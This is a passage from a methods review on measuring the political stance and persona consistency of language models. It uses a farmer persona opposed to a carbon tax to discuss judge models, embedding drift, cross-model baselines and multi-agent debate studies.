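Judges tend to identify the direction of a stance more reliably than its strength. For *IssueBench* (2025), which measures the stance of texts that models write for users, two researchers labelled 500 responses by hand, using five stance labels and one for refusals. They then tried 13 language models as judges, with eight prompts each. The judge discussed in most detail, Llama-3.1 70B, almost never confused the two sides. Most of its errors came from confusing responses that argued only for one side with responses that argued mostly for it. Such a judge could miss a change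 as small as Tom's move from 5 to 4, or report one that didn't happen.

Without hand labels, a researcher may not notice that a judge is unsuitable. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) first used a classifier from earlier work to sort answers into agreement and disagreement. The classifier performed poorly against hand labels, so the researchers trained a replacement on 1,320 of the models' answers.

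The wording of the question that prompts the text also affects the stance estimate. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared two sets of questions on six topics, including climate change. One set inserted a phrase for the topic and stance into fixed templates, such as "What is your opinion on …?". Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other set to resemble real users' messages. The two sets gave systematically different stance estimates for the same model. The difference was clearest when the user was meant to be neutral, because the inserted phrase pushed the estimate toward the stance it suggested. The models had no personas, but the same could happen to Tom if the researcher asks him about "the burden of a carbon tax" on one model and "the carbon tax" on another.

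### The judge's own leaning

If a judge adds half a point to every score, the offset cancels when the researcher subtracts one model's score from another's, or the baseline from a later score. The offset remains in the error, because the error compares the judge's score with the assigned stance, which comes from the prompt.

The offset can be mistaken for a difference between models when it depends on what a model writes. For example, Tom might oppose the tax equally on both models, but talk about his diesel bill on Model A and doubt climate science on Model B. A judge that leans towards climate action might treat the argument about climate science as more extreme and score Tom 4 on Model A and 5 on Model B. The researcher would then attribute the judge's one-point difference to the models.

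*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used three judges chosen from different parts of the political spectrum: Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.7-Sonnet. It checked them with three control texts, scored from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The left-leaning text averaged +50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one +15.5, and the judges agreed closely with one another. Using a panel like this averages out leanings that differ between judges, but not a leaning they share. The balanced text's score might reflect a shared left leaning or a slight left leaning in the text itself, and more agreement among models could not settle which.

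Judges that agree on a model's position may still disagree on how far it has shifted. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) used three judges and a scale from −10 to +10 to measure how far models shift when users reveal their identity or opinions. They assumed that each judge's bias stayed about the same across conditions and would therefore cancel out when they subtracted one score from another. The rank correlation between any two judges was at least 0.91 for the starting positions, but ranged from 0.38 to 0.76 for the shifts after a user had revealed both an identity and an opinion. Shifts are harder to measure than positions because they are often small and contain the errors of two scores. Two of the three judges were also among the 13 models tested, so they may have scored their own responses differently from those of other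 models.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias about countries in conflict, took several precautions against this. Its main judge was Claude Opus 4.5, and it tested no other Anthropic model. A second judge from another model family rescored all the responses. The researchers also hid the countries' names and compared the scores with human scores. Both judges ranked the models consistently, and hiding the names made little difference.

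Human raters can reveal a leaning that all the judges share. The raters score a sample of Tom's replies from each model without knowing which model wrote them, and the researcher compares their scores with the judges'. If the judges score Tom one point higher than the humans do on Model B but not on Model A, the gap between the models comes at least partly from the judges. The raters should hold a range of views on carbon taxes, since they have leanings too.

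### Yes-or-no reversals

Some studies ask the judge only whether the speaker has changed sides. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) had one model defend an argument for ten rounds against another that kept disagreeing. The personas described the challenger, not the defender. After each round, GPT-4o-mini compared the defender's reply with its initial position and returned 1 if the defender had flipped and 0 if it had held its position. The share of 1s is the flip rate for that round.

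The judge's instructions define a flip as advocating the opposite position, explicitly rejecting the original view, or adopting the challenger's. They count a "major reversal" but not "minor concessions", so Tom's move from 5 to 4 would score 0. This suits a debate, where a speaker may concede a good point without changing position.

Tom's neutral answer fits neither definition, because he no longer defends his opposition but doesn't support the tax either. The judge has to pick one, and two judges might pick differently. If Tom tends to end up neutral on Model A and firmly opposed on Model B, the difference in flip rates will depend on how the judge labels neutral answers. A third label for neutrality would avoid this.

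The classifier also compares later replies with the first one. A persona that starts on the wrong side and stays there counts as holding its position, so the researcher has to check separately that the first reply matches the assigned stance. Because a speaker can flip back, the flip rate in round ten may be lower than the share of speakers who flipped at any point.

### Distance between embeddings

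The lists of numbers that Yao used to compare opinions are called vectors, and the models that produce them are embedding models. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, used such vectors to measure how personas changed in conversations about everyday problems. They asked each persona the same three questions before and during the conversation, about its values, its way of coping with stress and its motivation. If $E(A_0)$ is the vector for the first answer and $E(A_t)$ the vector for the answer at turn $t$, the drift score is:

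$$\mathrm{Drift}_t = 1 - \cos\left(E(A_0),\,E(A_t)\right)$$

The score is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. It requires no rating scale or judge, but it doesn't show which way the persona moved, and it can't be converted into points on a stance scale, such as a move from 5 to 4. When Luo and Laban changed how they presented the conversation history to the models, average drift fell by between 0.006 and 0.042, depending on the model and question.

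A more serious problem for opinions is that embeddings capture the topic of a text much better than the side it takes. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, used three embedding models to retrieve arguments for or against a claim. In one test, 39.7% of the arguments that the best model retrieved were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Further training on pairs of opposing arguments cut this to 2%, but on another test set it raised the share of arguments about the wrong claim from 5.6% to 12.9%.

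The same weakness probably affects comparisons of two answers by one persona, although that is a different task from finding arguments. "I'm against the carbon tax because of my diesel bill" and "I'm for the carbon tax despite my diesel bill" could be close together, although Tom has reversed his position. A new reason for the same stance could produce a large distance, just as it could add to the variety that Yao measured. A large distance is therefore a reason to read the two answers, while a small distance is weak evidence that Tom's stance is the same.

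### One persona in surveys, essays and chats

Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, compared tasks directly. They gave personas to five models from three families. Each persona was defined by happiness, occupation, personality or politics, such as someone economically left-wing and socially libertarian. It filled in surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, answered single questions and replied twice in a short chat. The surveys had their own scoring rules. For everything else, GPT-4o chose a label for the response and rated its own confidence. Its agreement with human labels on 100 examples was 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

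Reusens and colleagues measured consistency with entropy. If $P(x)$ is the share of responses with label $x$, and there are $|X|$ possible labels, then:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)}{\log |X|}$$

With two labels, a persona that opposes the tax in all ten responses scores 0. One that opposes it in eight scores 0.72, and one that is evenly split scores 1.

Political personas were less consistent than happy or sad ones. On Llama-3.3 70B, their entropy averaged 0.40, compared with 0.07 for the happiness personas. On Qwen-2.5 32B, the figures were 0.41 and 0.18. Consistency also varied greatly by task, and was higher in surveys, essays and posts than in single answers and chats. In the last two, Reusens and colleagues found no significant difference in consistency between assigned and unassigned attributes.

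This doesn't mean the personas changed their minds when they chatted, because many of the questions, such as those about music, gave them little or no reason to mention politics. When GPT-4o had little confidence in a label, the researchers treated the response as neutral and counted it as a random pick, so saying nothing about politics raised the entropy just as a contradiction would. Entropy also doesn't measure direction, so a persona that always expresses the opposite of its assigned stance scores a perfect 0. Measuring Tom's position in a chat would require the neighbour to bring up the carbon tax and the researcher to count replies without a stance separately.

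### Asking without reminding

To get a rating at every turn, the researcher has to keep asking Tom for one. If his answers stay in the conversation, they become part of the model's input for his next reply. An answer such as "I strongly oppose it" then works much like a second copy of the stance line, and Tom may keep his position longer than he would have without the questions.

The effect could differ between models. When Tosato and colleagues kept earlier questions and answers visible, models with at least 50 billion parameters answered more consistently than when each question stood alone, but smaller models answered less consistently. The earlier questions were different items from the same questionnaire, so this doesn't directly test repeating one question. But it suggests that repetition could make Tom's answers more consistent on a large model and less consistent on a small one, which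 the researcher would mistake for a difference in how well the models keep a persona.

Luo and Laban avoided this by asking their questions in a separate copy of the conversation. Before each turn, they sent the same model the same system prompt, the conversation so far and the questions, and recorded its answers. The real conversation then continued without the questions or answers in it. Each copy has to start from the real conversation, because a copy of an earlier copy would include the old answers. The researcher can also make several copies at the same turn, to repeat a question or change the order of the questions, without affecting the rest of the run.

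What Tom tells a researcher in a copy of the conversation may still differ from what he tells his neighbour. In the ADHD study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, self-reports held steady while judges' ratings of the moderate persona's behaviour fell. How the researcher introduces the question may add to the difference. *ContextEcho* (2026), which measures how far models drift from an assistant's manner during long coding sessions, begins each question by telling the model to set the coding task aside for a moment. A similar opening would interrupt Tom's argument just when his neighbour was pressing him. The researcher can therefore also have a judge score Tom's replies to the neighbour. *ContextEcho*'s judge saw only the question and the answer, without being told the condition or the point in the session. A judge of Tom's replies likewise should not be told the turn or the underlying model.

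## Whether the same persona starts from the same position on different models

A researcher can measure Tom's baseline stance on each model before his neighbour speaks, then compare the scores. Here are invented scores for three personas, from 1 (firmly against the carbon tax) to 7 (firmly for it).

| Persona | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tom, who opposes the tax | 2 | 3 |
| A neighbour with mixed views | 3 | 5 |
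| A climate campaigner | 7 | 7 |

The personas fall in the same order on both models, but two of them have different baseline stances, and the neighbour leans against the tax on one model and for it on the other. If $s_{pm}$ is the baseline stance of persona $p$ on model $m$, equal order means that $s_{pA} < s_{qA}$ exactly when $s_{pB} < s_{qB}$. Equal position means that $s_{pA} = s_{pB}$ for every persona. Equal position guarantees equal order, but not the other way round. The gap between models also differs by persona (1, 2 and 0 points), which is a persona–model interaction.

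If a researcher only wants to know whether farmers oppose the tax more than campaigners do, the personas just need to fall in the same order on each model. But a researcher who gives Tom to several models to compare how well they argue needs him to start from the same position on each one.

### ADHD traits on seven models

The ADHD study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues measured traits rather than opinions, but it has enough personas and models to check both kinds of agreement. In the first experiment, each model described a typical workday in the persona's voice and filled in a 12-question symptom scale. Judge models then read the description, without seeing the persona prompt, and scored it on the observers' version of the same scale. Each of the three personas came in three wordings, and a fourth condition had no persona. Running each combination 50 times produced 3,473 usable conversations.

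The table gives the average self-reported score out of 36 and, in the last column, the judges' score for the moderate persona.

| Model | No persona | Low | Moderate | High | Moderate, judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 1.4 | 15.7 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.9 | 1.1 | 18.7 | 30.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 0.0 | 18.9 | 31.3 | 16.6 |
| GPT 5.1 | 16.1 | 2.2 | 19.0 | 27.2 | 18.6 |
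| GPT OSS 120B | 17.5 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 28.6 | 14.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 12.4 | 0.7 | 17.5 | 29.7 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5 | 2.3 | 17.4 | 25.8 | 13.6 |

The three personas rank in the same order on all seven models, and their average scores don't overlap across models. For example, the high persona's lowest average (25.8) is above the moderate persona's highest (22.1). The persona therefore accounts for nearly all of the variance in self-reports, and the model for almost none.

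The positions match less well across models. The moderate persona reports 6.4 points more on GPT OSS than on Claude, but the high persona reports 0.8 points less. The study's variance analysis has no persona–model interaction term, so it can't represent a gap between models that differs by persona.

The persona prompt brought the models' average scores closer together, from up to 10 points apart without it. It raised DeepSeek's score by 10.8 points but lowered Claude's by 2.2, so Claude's answers indicated fewer symptoms as a person with moderate ADHD than as itself. The scores without a persona may not mean much, though, because the judges found hardly any symptoms in the no-persona workday descriptions (2.2 points on average).

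Which model exaggerates the persona most also depends on whether the models score themselves or judges score them. GPT OSS gave the moderate persona the highest self-reported score of any model, but ranked fifth in the judges' scores. To check the judges, five psychologists rated 20 of the descriptions, and their average scores agreed closely with the judges' (an intraclass correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). All 20 came from Claude and Gemini, which also served as judges, so the check doesn't show that the judges scored the other five models' descriptions equally well.

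Using sentences instead of ratings in the prompt raised the moderate persona's self-report by six points but lowered the high persona's by only 1.9. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues treat the two wordings as equivalent, but the moderate version with ratings calls the symptoms "mild" and says they cause "only minor disruption", while the version in sentences says they occur "sometimes" or "occasionally". Part of the six-point difference may therefore come from how the symptoms are described rather than from the change of format.

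### The same personas over 18 turns

In the second experiment, the personas talked for 18 turns with a partner that asked simple follow-up questions and offered no opinions. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues collected 1,370 of these conversations and measured the persona after turns 6, 12 and 18. They did not measure it before the conversation, so the results show only changes after turn 6.

Averaged over the models, the self-reports of all three personas held steady, but the judges' scores fell by 3.5 points for the high persona and by less for the moderate one. Some of the models accounted for most of this decline. For the moderate persona, GPT 5.1 fell from 13.4 to 8.7, while Claude fell only from 14.5 to 13.8 and Gemini rose from 14.8 to 15.1. The gap between the highest and lowest of the seven models grew from 4.5 points at turn 6 to 7.1 at turn 18 in the judges' scores, but barely changed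 in the self-reports, from 4.5 to 4.7.

The judges' agreement also fell over the conversation, from 0.83 to 0.69, so the later scores are less certain. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues add that the conversation may have moved to subjects where ADHD is less visible, or judges may score long texts differently from short ones.

The two experiments also differ in which model played the moderate persona more strongly. In the single workday descriptions, the judges gave DeepSeek's version 18.0 and Claude's 10.0. After six turns of conversation, DeepSeek's scored 10.3 and Claude's 14.5. Both experiments used the same persona prompts, judges and request to describe a workday. If opinions behave similarly, a researcher who finds Tom firmer on Model A in a one-off answer can't assume he will also be firmer there in a conversation.

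### Political positions with and without a label

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 briefly described personas. The test scores respondents from −10 to +10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

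At first, the researchers added no political label to the 200,000 persona descriptions. Most personas landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass on every model, but their spread varied widely between models. The same personas reached 14% of the compass on Qwen2.5-7B and 49% on Llama-3.1-70B. These figures depend heavily on outliers, because one unusual persona is enough to count a small area as reached. The average distance from the centre of the group was also larger on the Llama model, at 1.45 compared with 0.76 on the Qwen model.

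Bernardelle and colleagues then added an explicit label before every description and measured how far the average persona moved. Positive numbers in this table mean a move to the right or towards authoritarian positions.

| Model | "Right-authoritarian": economic | "Right-authoritarian": social | "Left-libertarian": economic | "Left-libertarian": social |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
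| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr-7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

(For Qwen2.5-72B, the paper's text gives smaller left-libertarian shifts than its table, −1.34 and −1.64.)

The right-authoritarian label moved the larger models much further than the left-libertarian one did, probably because most personas were already left-libertarian and had little room to move. The larger models also responded more alike than the small ones. Under the right-authoritarian label, the larger models' economic shifts were within 0.9 points of one another, while the four small models' shifts ranged from 1.42 to 4.52.

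On three of the small models, the left-libertarian label moved the personas to the economic right. On Qwen2.5-7B, it moved them further right than the right-authoritarian label did. Bernardelle and colleagues suspect that small models can't express economic nuance. Another possibility is that "libertarian" had its American sense of support for free markets in these models, and that "left" had less effect on their answers. In either case, the same label moved personas in opposite economic directions on different models. All seven models are far less capable than current ones, so this mistake may have become rare.

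Two models can shift equally far and still end up at different positions, because each starts from its own average without a label. The average is also a poor guide to any one persona's position. After the right-authoritarian label, the personas on Llama-3.1-70B were more scattered than before (an average distance of 2.28 from the centre, up from 1.45), but those on Qwen2.5-72B were only slightly more scattered (1.42, up from 1.28). On the Llama model, the rest of the description apparently still affected where a labelled persona stood.

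Descriptions without a label can also push a persona in a political direction. Bernardelle and colleagues sorted the personas into 15 themes and found that business-related personas leaned to the right of their model's average, while history-related ones leaned to the left. The directions were the same in the Llama and Qwen models they compared, but the effect was stronger in the larger models and faint in Qwen2.5-7B. Tom runs a farm, so a large model might infer more about his economic views from his job than a small one would.

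### Moral judgements across runs and personas

A model's answers can vary because the persona has changed or because the model is answering again. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) separates these two effects. Its questionnaire asks how relevant certain considerations are to right and wrong, and how far the respondent agrees with moral statements. The agreement questions, about half of the total, measure something close to a stance. Fifteen models from six families answered the questionnaire's 30 questions on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times for each of 100 personas.

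Let $\sigma_{pq}$ be the standard deviation of persona $p$'s repeated answers to question $q$, and let $\bar{\sigma}$ be its average over all personas and questions. Let $\tau_q$ be the standard deviation of the personas' average answers to question $q$. Moral robustness $R$ and moral susceptibility $S$ are then:

$$R = \frac{1}{\bar{\sigma}}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\tau_q$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions. A robust model repeats itself, and a susceptible one changes its answers a lot from one persona to another. The families rank as follows, with the most robust at the top.

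| Family | Robustness | Typical variation between runs | Susceptibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 92–108 | 0.01 points | 0.75 |
| Gemini | 10–28 | 0.04–0.10 points | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT | 10–14 | 0.07–0.10 points | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama | 4.4–4.6 | 0.22–0.23 points | 0.67–0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 3.3–4.1 | 0.25–0.31 points | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok | 3.3 | 0.30 points | 0.77–0.92 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about 33 times as robust as the least robust model, but this ratio exaggerates differences between models that hardly vary, because robustness is one divided by the variation. Even the least robust models typically vary by only about 0.3 points on a scale of 0 to 5. The tests also ran at a temperature of only 0.1. Costa and colleagues tested five OpenAI models at other temperatures, and their robustness fell quickly as the temperature rose, although their ranking stayed the same.

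Model family explains 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and Costa and colleagues conclude that robustness comes mainly from post-training. They attribute susceptibility to pretraining, when models learn to predict text, because susceptibility differs less between models and shows no clear family pattern. The evidence for this second claim is weaker, because family still explained 54% of the variation in susceptibility, though this wasn't statistically significant with only 15 models. The study also compared finished models without observing any stage of their training.

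Neither measure shows whether a persona holds the same position on two models. Suppose Tom and the campaigner rate the importance of respect for authority at 4 and 2 on Model A, and at 2 and 4 on Model B. If each model gives the same answers every time, the two models have the same robustness and the same susceptibility, even though each persona's rating differs between them. Adding a point to every answer on one model also wouldn't change either measure, as long as no answer hit the end of the scale.

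The averages for individual personas offer limited evidence about starting position. One persona's rating of authority averaged 4.58 across the models, with a standard error of 0.08 over models and runs. Another's averaged 3.18, with a standard error of 0.21. The models seem to have differed more on the second persona, whose average is in the middle of the scale, but ratings close to the maximum have less room to vary.

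### Whether a persona's effect points the same way

In *MatrAIx*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether more recent models rank groups of personas in the same order. MatrAIx is a system for testing products on simulated users, and it measures their decisions rather than their political opinions. In most of its eight tasks, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each played about a thousand personas. For every task, the researchers grouped the personas by one attribute, such as age or trust, and ranked the groups by how often they gave a certain answer. They then compared the models' rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

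The models agreed most clearly on a task in which personas talked to a chatbot connected with OpenBB, a financial research platform, and said whether they would keep using it. All three models put the four trust groups in the same order. Random orders would all match less than once in 500 times.

Results on the other tasks were less clear. When Li and colleagues ranked age groups by how likely they were to schedule a medical check-up, the correlation was 0.26 between GPT and Opus, but −0.77 between Opus and Haiku. Over all 22 comparisons, 14 were positive and the median was 0.29. In most tasks, the groups barely differed on at least one of the models, so their order on that model was mostly chance. These figures therefore don't show that the models contradicted one another.

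Even where the order matched, the positions were far apart. The table shows how often the personas gave a particular answer in four of the tasks.

| Answer | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would stop using the OpenBB chatbot | 18.5% | 14.5% | 71.9% |
| Hesitates or worse after a price rise | 98.3% | 27.0% | 83.3% |
| Chooses a paid Notion plan | 75.8% | 23.2% | 93.9% |
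| Very likely to schedule a check-up in time | 50.5% | 41.4% | 29.7% |

A company that asked personas about the price rise would expect nearly everyone to hesitate if it used GPT 5.5, but most to buy if it used Opus. The two Claude models also differed more from each other on the chatbot than Opus did from GPT, so being in the same family didn't make their answers similar.

Li and colleagues also checked whether a persona gave the same answer on two models. Over 88 questions, the median Cohen's kappa was essentially zero, the level expected by chance, for every pair of models. Two models often gave the same answer, but mostly because nearly all personas on both models chose it, and which persona was answering made little difference.

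The result may exaggerate the disagreement. GPT and Opus reported the persona's age group correctly in only about 16–17% of trials, the rate expected from guessing among six groups, while Haiku reported it correctly every time. Either GPT and Opus did not use this part of the persona, or the task presented or recorded it incorrectly. The persona did influence their answers elsewhere, since trust separated the groups on all three models in the chatbot task.

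The experiments by Zhou and colleagues on small open models show the direction and the size of persona effects together. The effect of an attribute such as risk tolerance is the change in a model's preference for answer A over answer B:

$$d = \log\frac{P(A \mid \text{high})}{P(B \mid \text{high})} - \log\frac{P(A \mid \text{low})}{P(B \mid \text{low})}$$

A positive $d$ means that high risk tolerance makes answer A more likely. To test whether effects carry over between models, Zhou and colleagues multiplied all of one model's effects by a single number and used the results to predict another model's effects on new questions. This removed a median of 47% of the squared error compared with predicting no effect. The figure would be 100% if the two models' effects were perfectly proportional and about zero if they were unrelated. Tülu's effects predicted Llama-3.1's best, at 70%, and the two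 models share a base model. Predicting a model's effects from its own effects before post-training removed 62–79% of the error.

The models thus agree to a fair extent on how an attribute affects answers, but one model can't stand in for another. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a persona starts from the same position on each model. The measure subtracts one answer from another, which removes any leaning that a model adds to both. If Model B made every persona more favourable to a carbon tax by the same amount, the gap between farmers and campaigners would stay the same.

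Each of these personas was one short statement. When Zhou and colleagues put a single trait into a full profile, the trait kept only 2–10% of its effect in the base models. They did not use full profiles in the direct comparison between models, so its results may not apply to a persona as detailed as Tom.

### When order and position agree

In both the ADHD study and *MatrAIx*, models that put the personas in the same order still gave them different positions. Separating order from position resolves much of the apparent conflict between the ADHD study, which seems to show that personas carry over between models, and *MatrAIx*, which seems to show that they hardly do. The ADHD prompts described the symptoms that the questionnaire asked about, and the three personas were far apart, so it would have been surprising if a model had mixed up their order. Most attributes in *MatrAIx* were less closely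 related to the decision. The exception was trust in a task about trusting a chatbot, which produced the same order on all three models.

Tom's stance line gives the direction of his position, so most capable models will probably put him below the campaigner. The distance between them is harder to predict, and a line such as "You have mixed feelings about a carbon tax" would make his position depend even more on the model.

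The ADHD results support this, though less strongly for differences between models than between wordings. Self-report scores from the highest- and lowest-scoring models differed by 6.4 points for the moderate persona, 5.5 for the high one and 2.3 for the low one. In the judges' scores, the gap was 8.6 points for the moderate persona and 5.8 for the high one. The low persona's gap is small partly because scores can't go below zero. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest that an extreme description gives the model clearer guidance, but also that people with moderate symptoms may really be harder to describe consistently.

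Extreme positions can also be hard to match across models when they are far from a model's default. The right-authoritarian label in Bernardelle and colleagues' study is clear, but the small models still followed it to very different degrees. A firm opponent of a carbon tax may therefore be easier to match across models than a neutral neighbour, but only if all the models can move that far and don't refuse to.

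### Personas with an assigned opinion

No published study appears to have given one detailed persona with an assigned opinion to several current models and compared their first answers. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which the models had to infer the persona's opinions. For example, Suchecki and Florès used European survey personas and found that the personas' views on immigration differed widely between Gemini and GPT. Fu and colleagues gave political personas to five models, and the choice of persona accounted for 11% to 25% of the variance in stance, depending on the model.

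*Hidden Consensus* (2026), a study of human feedback, assigned stances to models without using personas. It instructed DeepSeek-V4-Flash to agree with the position in each prompt, GPT-5-Nano to disagree and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to be diplomatic. The models didn't consistently follow these instructions, and on sensitive subjects their answers sometimes became hedged or non-committal whatever the assigned stance. Because each model received only one stance, any difference in compliance could come from either the model or the stance. The study does show that researchers can't assume even a recent model will take the stance it is assigned.

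The design in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) would suit a direct comparison between models. Its personas live in an invented town, Aldenvale, which has to choose between expanding rail and keeping its roads. The prompt describes each resident's position with one of nine phrases, from complete opposition to rail, through "genuinely torn and balanced", to complete commitment. A separate question then asks for the resident's stance as a number from 0 to 100. A researcher could give all nine phrases to several models and check whether the models rank them in the same order and how much their numbers differ for each phrase.

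The invented town is meant to keep the models' existing opinions out of the answers. It may not fully succeed, because a model that generally favours public transport could favour it in Aldenvale too. Asking each model the same question without a persona would show whether it has such a leaning.

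## How the position holds in debates between models

A baseline reading records Tom's position before anyone has contradicted him. In a debate, his neighbour challenges his reasons, and he may change his position. Another language model usually plays the neighbour, whose position can also change. If the two end up closer together, the researcher has to find out which of them moved and whether the arguments contributed.

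### Partisan personas and an agent with no party

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had a model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats. The instructions for these stories stated each party's view of gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, so every persona had a position on all four. A Republican and a Democrat then debated one of these subjects with a third agent, whose entire persona prompt was "You are an American". The same model played all three. Taubenfeld and colleagues took the third agent's position as the model's default stance, although even this short prompt assigns a persona.

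The agents rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10 before each debate and again each time all three had spoken. The researchers left these ratings out of the conversation the agents saw. They ran 40 debates per topic, with different partisans each time, and averaged the ratings.

On GPT-3.5, the agent with no party hardly moved, and the partisans moved towards it. On gun violence, racism and climate change, the agent with no party leaned towards the Democrats, and the Republicans gave up much of their position. On illegal immigration, it leaned to neither side, and both partisans moved towards the middle. The largest shifts came in the first three replies, and little changed after the ninth. Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B behaved similarly. All three models are far weaker than current ones, so shifts of this size may no longer be typical. The follow-up experiments are still useful for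 working out why the agents shifted.

In the climate debates, the Republican faced two speakers who disagreed with him, so he might have given in to a majority. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore removed the agent with no party, and the Republicans still moved. Republicans also became more moderate when they debated other Republicans, with or without the third agent, and Democrats debating Democrats moved towards the model's default too. People tend to become more polarised when they talk with their own side. Hobolt and colleagues (2023) found this in an experiment where Labour and Conservative supporters in England discussed policy, which Taubenfeld and colleagues use for comparison.

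Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the model's default. They had a Republican agent on Mistral answer 100 political questions 20 times each, then fine-tuned the model on those answers. With the persona prompts unchanged, all three agents rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious than before. Fine-tuning on a Democrat's answers had the opposite effect. The shift was larger when training could adjust more weights. On racism, the final rating of the agent with no party fell from 8.4 to 5.1 when training could adjust the fewest weights, and to 1.9 when it could adjust the most.

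This is good evidence that a model's default affects the positions of its personas, because the prompts stayed the same and only the model changed. It is weaker evidence about how positions move during a debate, because training a model to answer political questions like a Republican may change how it plays every persona from the first rating onwards. If the training lowered a persona's starting stance by two points without changing how far it moved during the debate, the final rating would still fall. The heaviest training also cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 59% to 49%, so the model may have become worse at following persona prompts.

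### Republicans who move further than Democrats

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, repeated the three-way debate on five other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2. They replaced the broad subjects with specific questions, such as whether a city should accept a factory that would create jobs but damage the environment. They ran each debate ten times, with opening statements, ten rounds and closing statements each time. A judge model, Mistral 7B, scored every statement from 1 to 7, instead of the agents being asked for ratings.

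The Democrat and the neutral agent mostly stayed near their starting positions, while the Republican moved towards them. There were exceptions on Llama 3.2. In the gun debates, the Republican at first became more open to stricter laws and then returned to firmer opposition. In the factory debates, all three agents opposed the factory, and the Republican's opposition grew.

The scores of DeepSeek-R1's Republican, Democrat and neutral agents stayed close together on every topic. In interviews before the debates, its Republican persona had also matched its assigned politics less well than the other models' Republican personas had. A study that reported only drift could rate DeepSeek-R1's personas as very stable, because they started so close together.

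The Republicans' larger shift fits a default that leans towards the Democrats, but the set-up may have contributed. The neutral agent's scores were usually closer to the Democrat's, so the Republican was again outnumbered. When Bandaru and colleagues tried all six speaking orders, the agents' first scores on three of the four topics leaned towards the side that spoke first, but this effect had mostly gone by the closing statements.

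The announcement of a final round also changed the result. Bandaru and colleagues expected agents to return to their opening positions once they had to commit themselves, and measured this with a ratio:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{mean}} - A_{\text{final}}}{A_{\text{mean}} - A_{\text{first}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{first}}$ is the score of the opening statement, $A_{\text{mean}}$ is the average over the middle rounds, and $A_{\text{final}}$ is the last score. An agent that returns fully to its opening position scores 1, and one that moves further away scores below 0. When the closing statement was announced, the neutral agents averaged 0.43 and the Republicans −2.18. Without the announcement, the Republicans averaged −0.03. The ratio becomes very large when the middle rounds are close to the opening statement, so the exact figure means little, but the negative sign suggests that Republicans conceded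 most when summing up. Tom could likewise oppose the tax for ten rounds and then concede half of it in his closing statement.

Bandaru and colleagues also ran the three agents on different models. The neutral agent did not side with whichever partisan shared its model, so using the same model was apparently not enough to make two agents agree.

### Twenty turns between different models

The main experiment in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) compared debates in which one model played both agents with debates between two different models. The agents debated each of 20 controversial topics, including free college tuition, zoos and the death penalty, for 20 turns. Most of the models were small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

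One agent supported a proposal and the other opposed it. The system prompt assigned each agent a viewpoint that it "intrinsically" believed, along with a few reasons. One reason for opposing free tuition, for example, was that it would cost taxpayers billions. These are roles rather than full personas, because they have no name, age, job or manner of speaking. But they include reasons, which Tom's prompt leaves out.

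After every turn, the agents rated six statements from 1 to 5, with the whole conversation in view. Two statements were arguments for the proposal, two were arguments against it, and two directly measured support and opposition. One of the favourable statements about tuition was that everyone deserves the opportunity to get a college education. An agent could agree with that and still oppose the proposal, so a small move towards the middle may come from agreement on points that were never in dispute.

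Ko and Geiping also ran discussions in which the same model played both agents and neither agent had a side. The models settled at different positions. Grok 4.1 stayed on the supportive side, and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint. Because the topics were so varied, a supportive average probably reflects a model's readiness to endorse proposals more than its politics.

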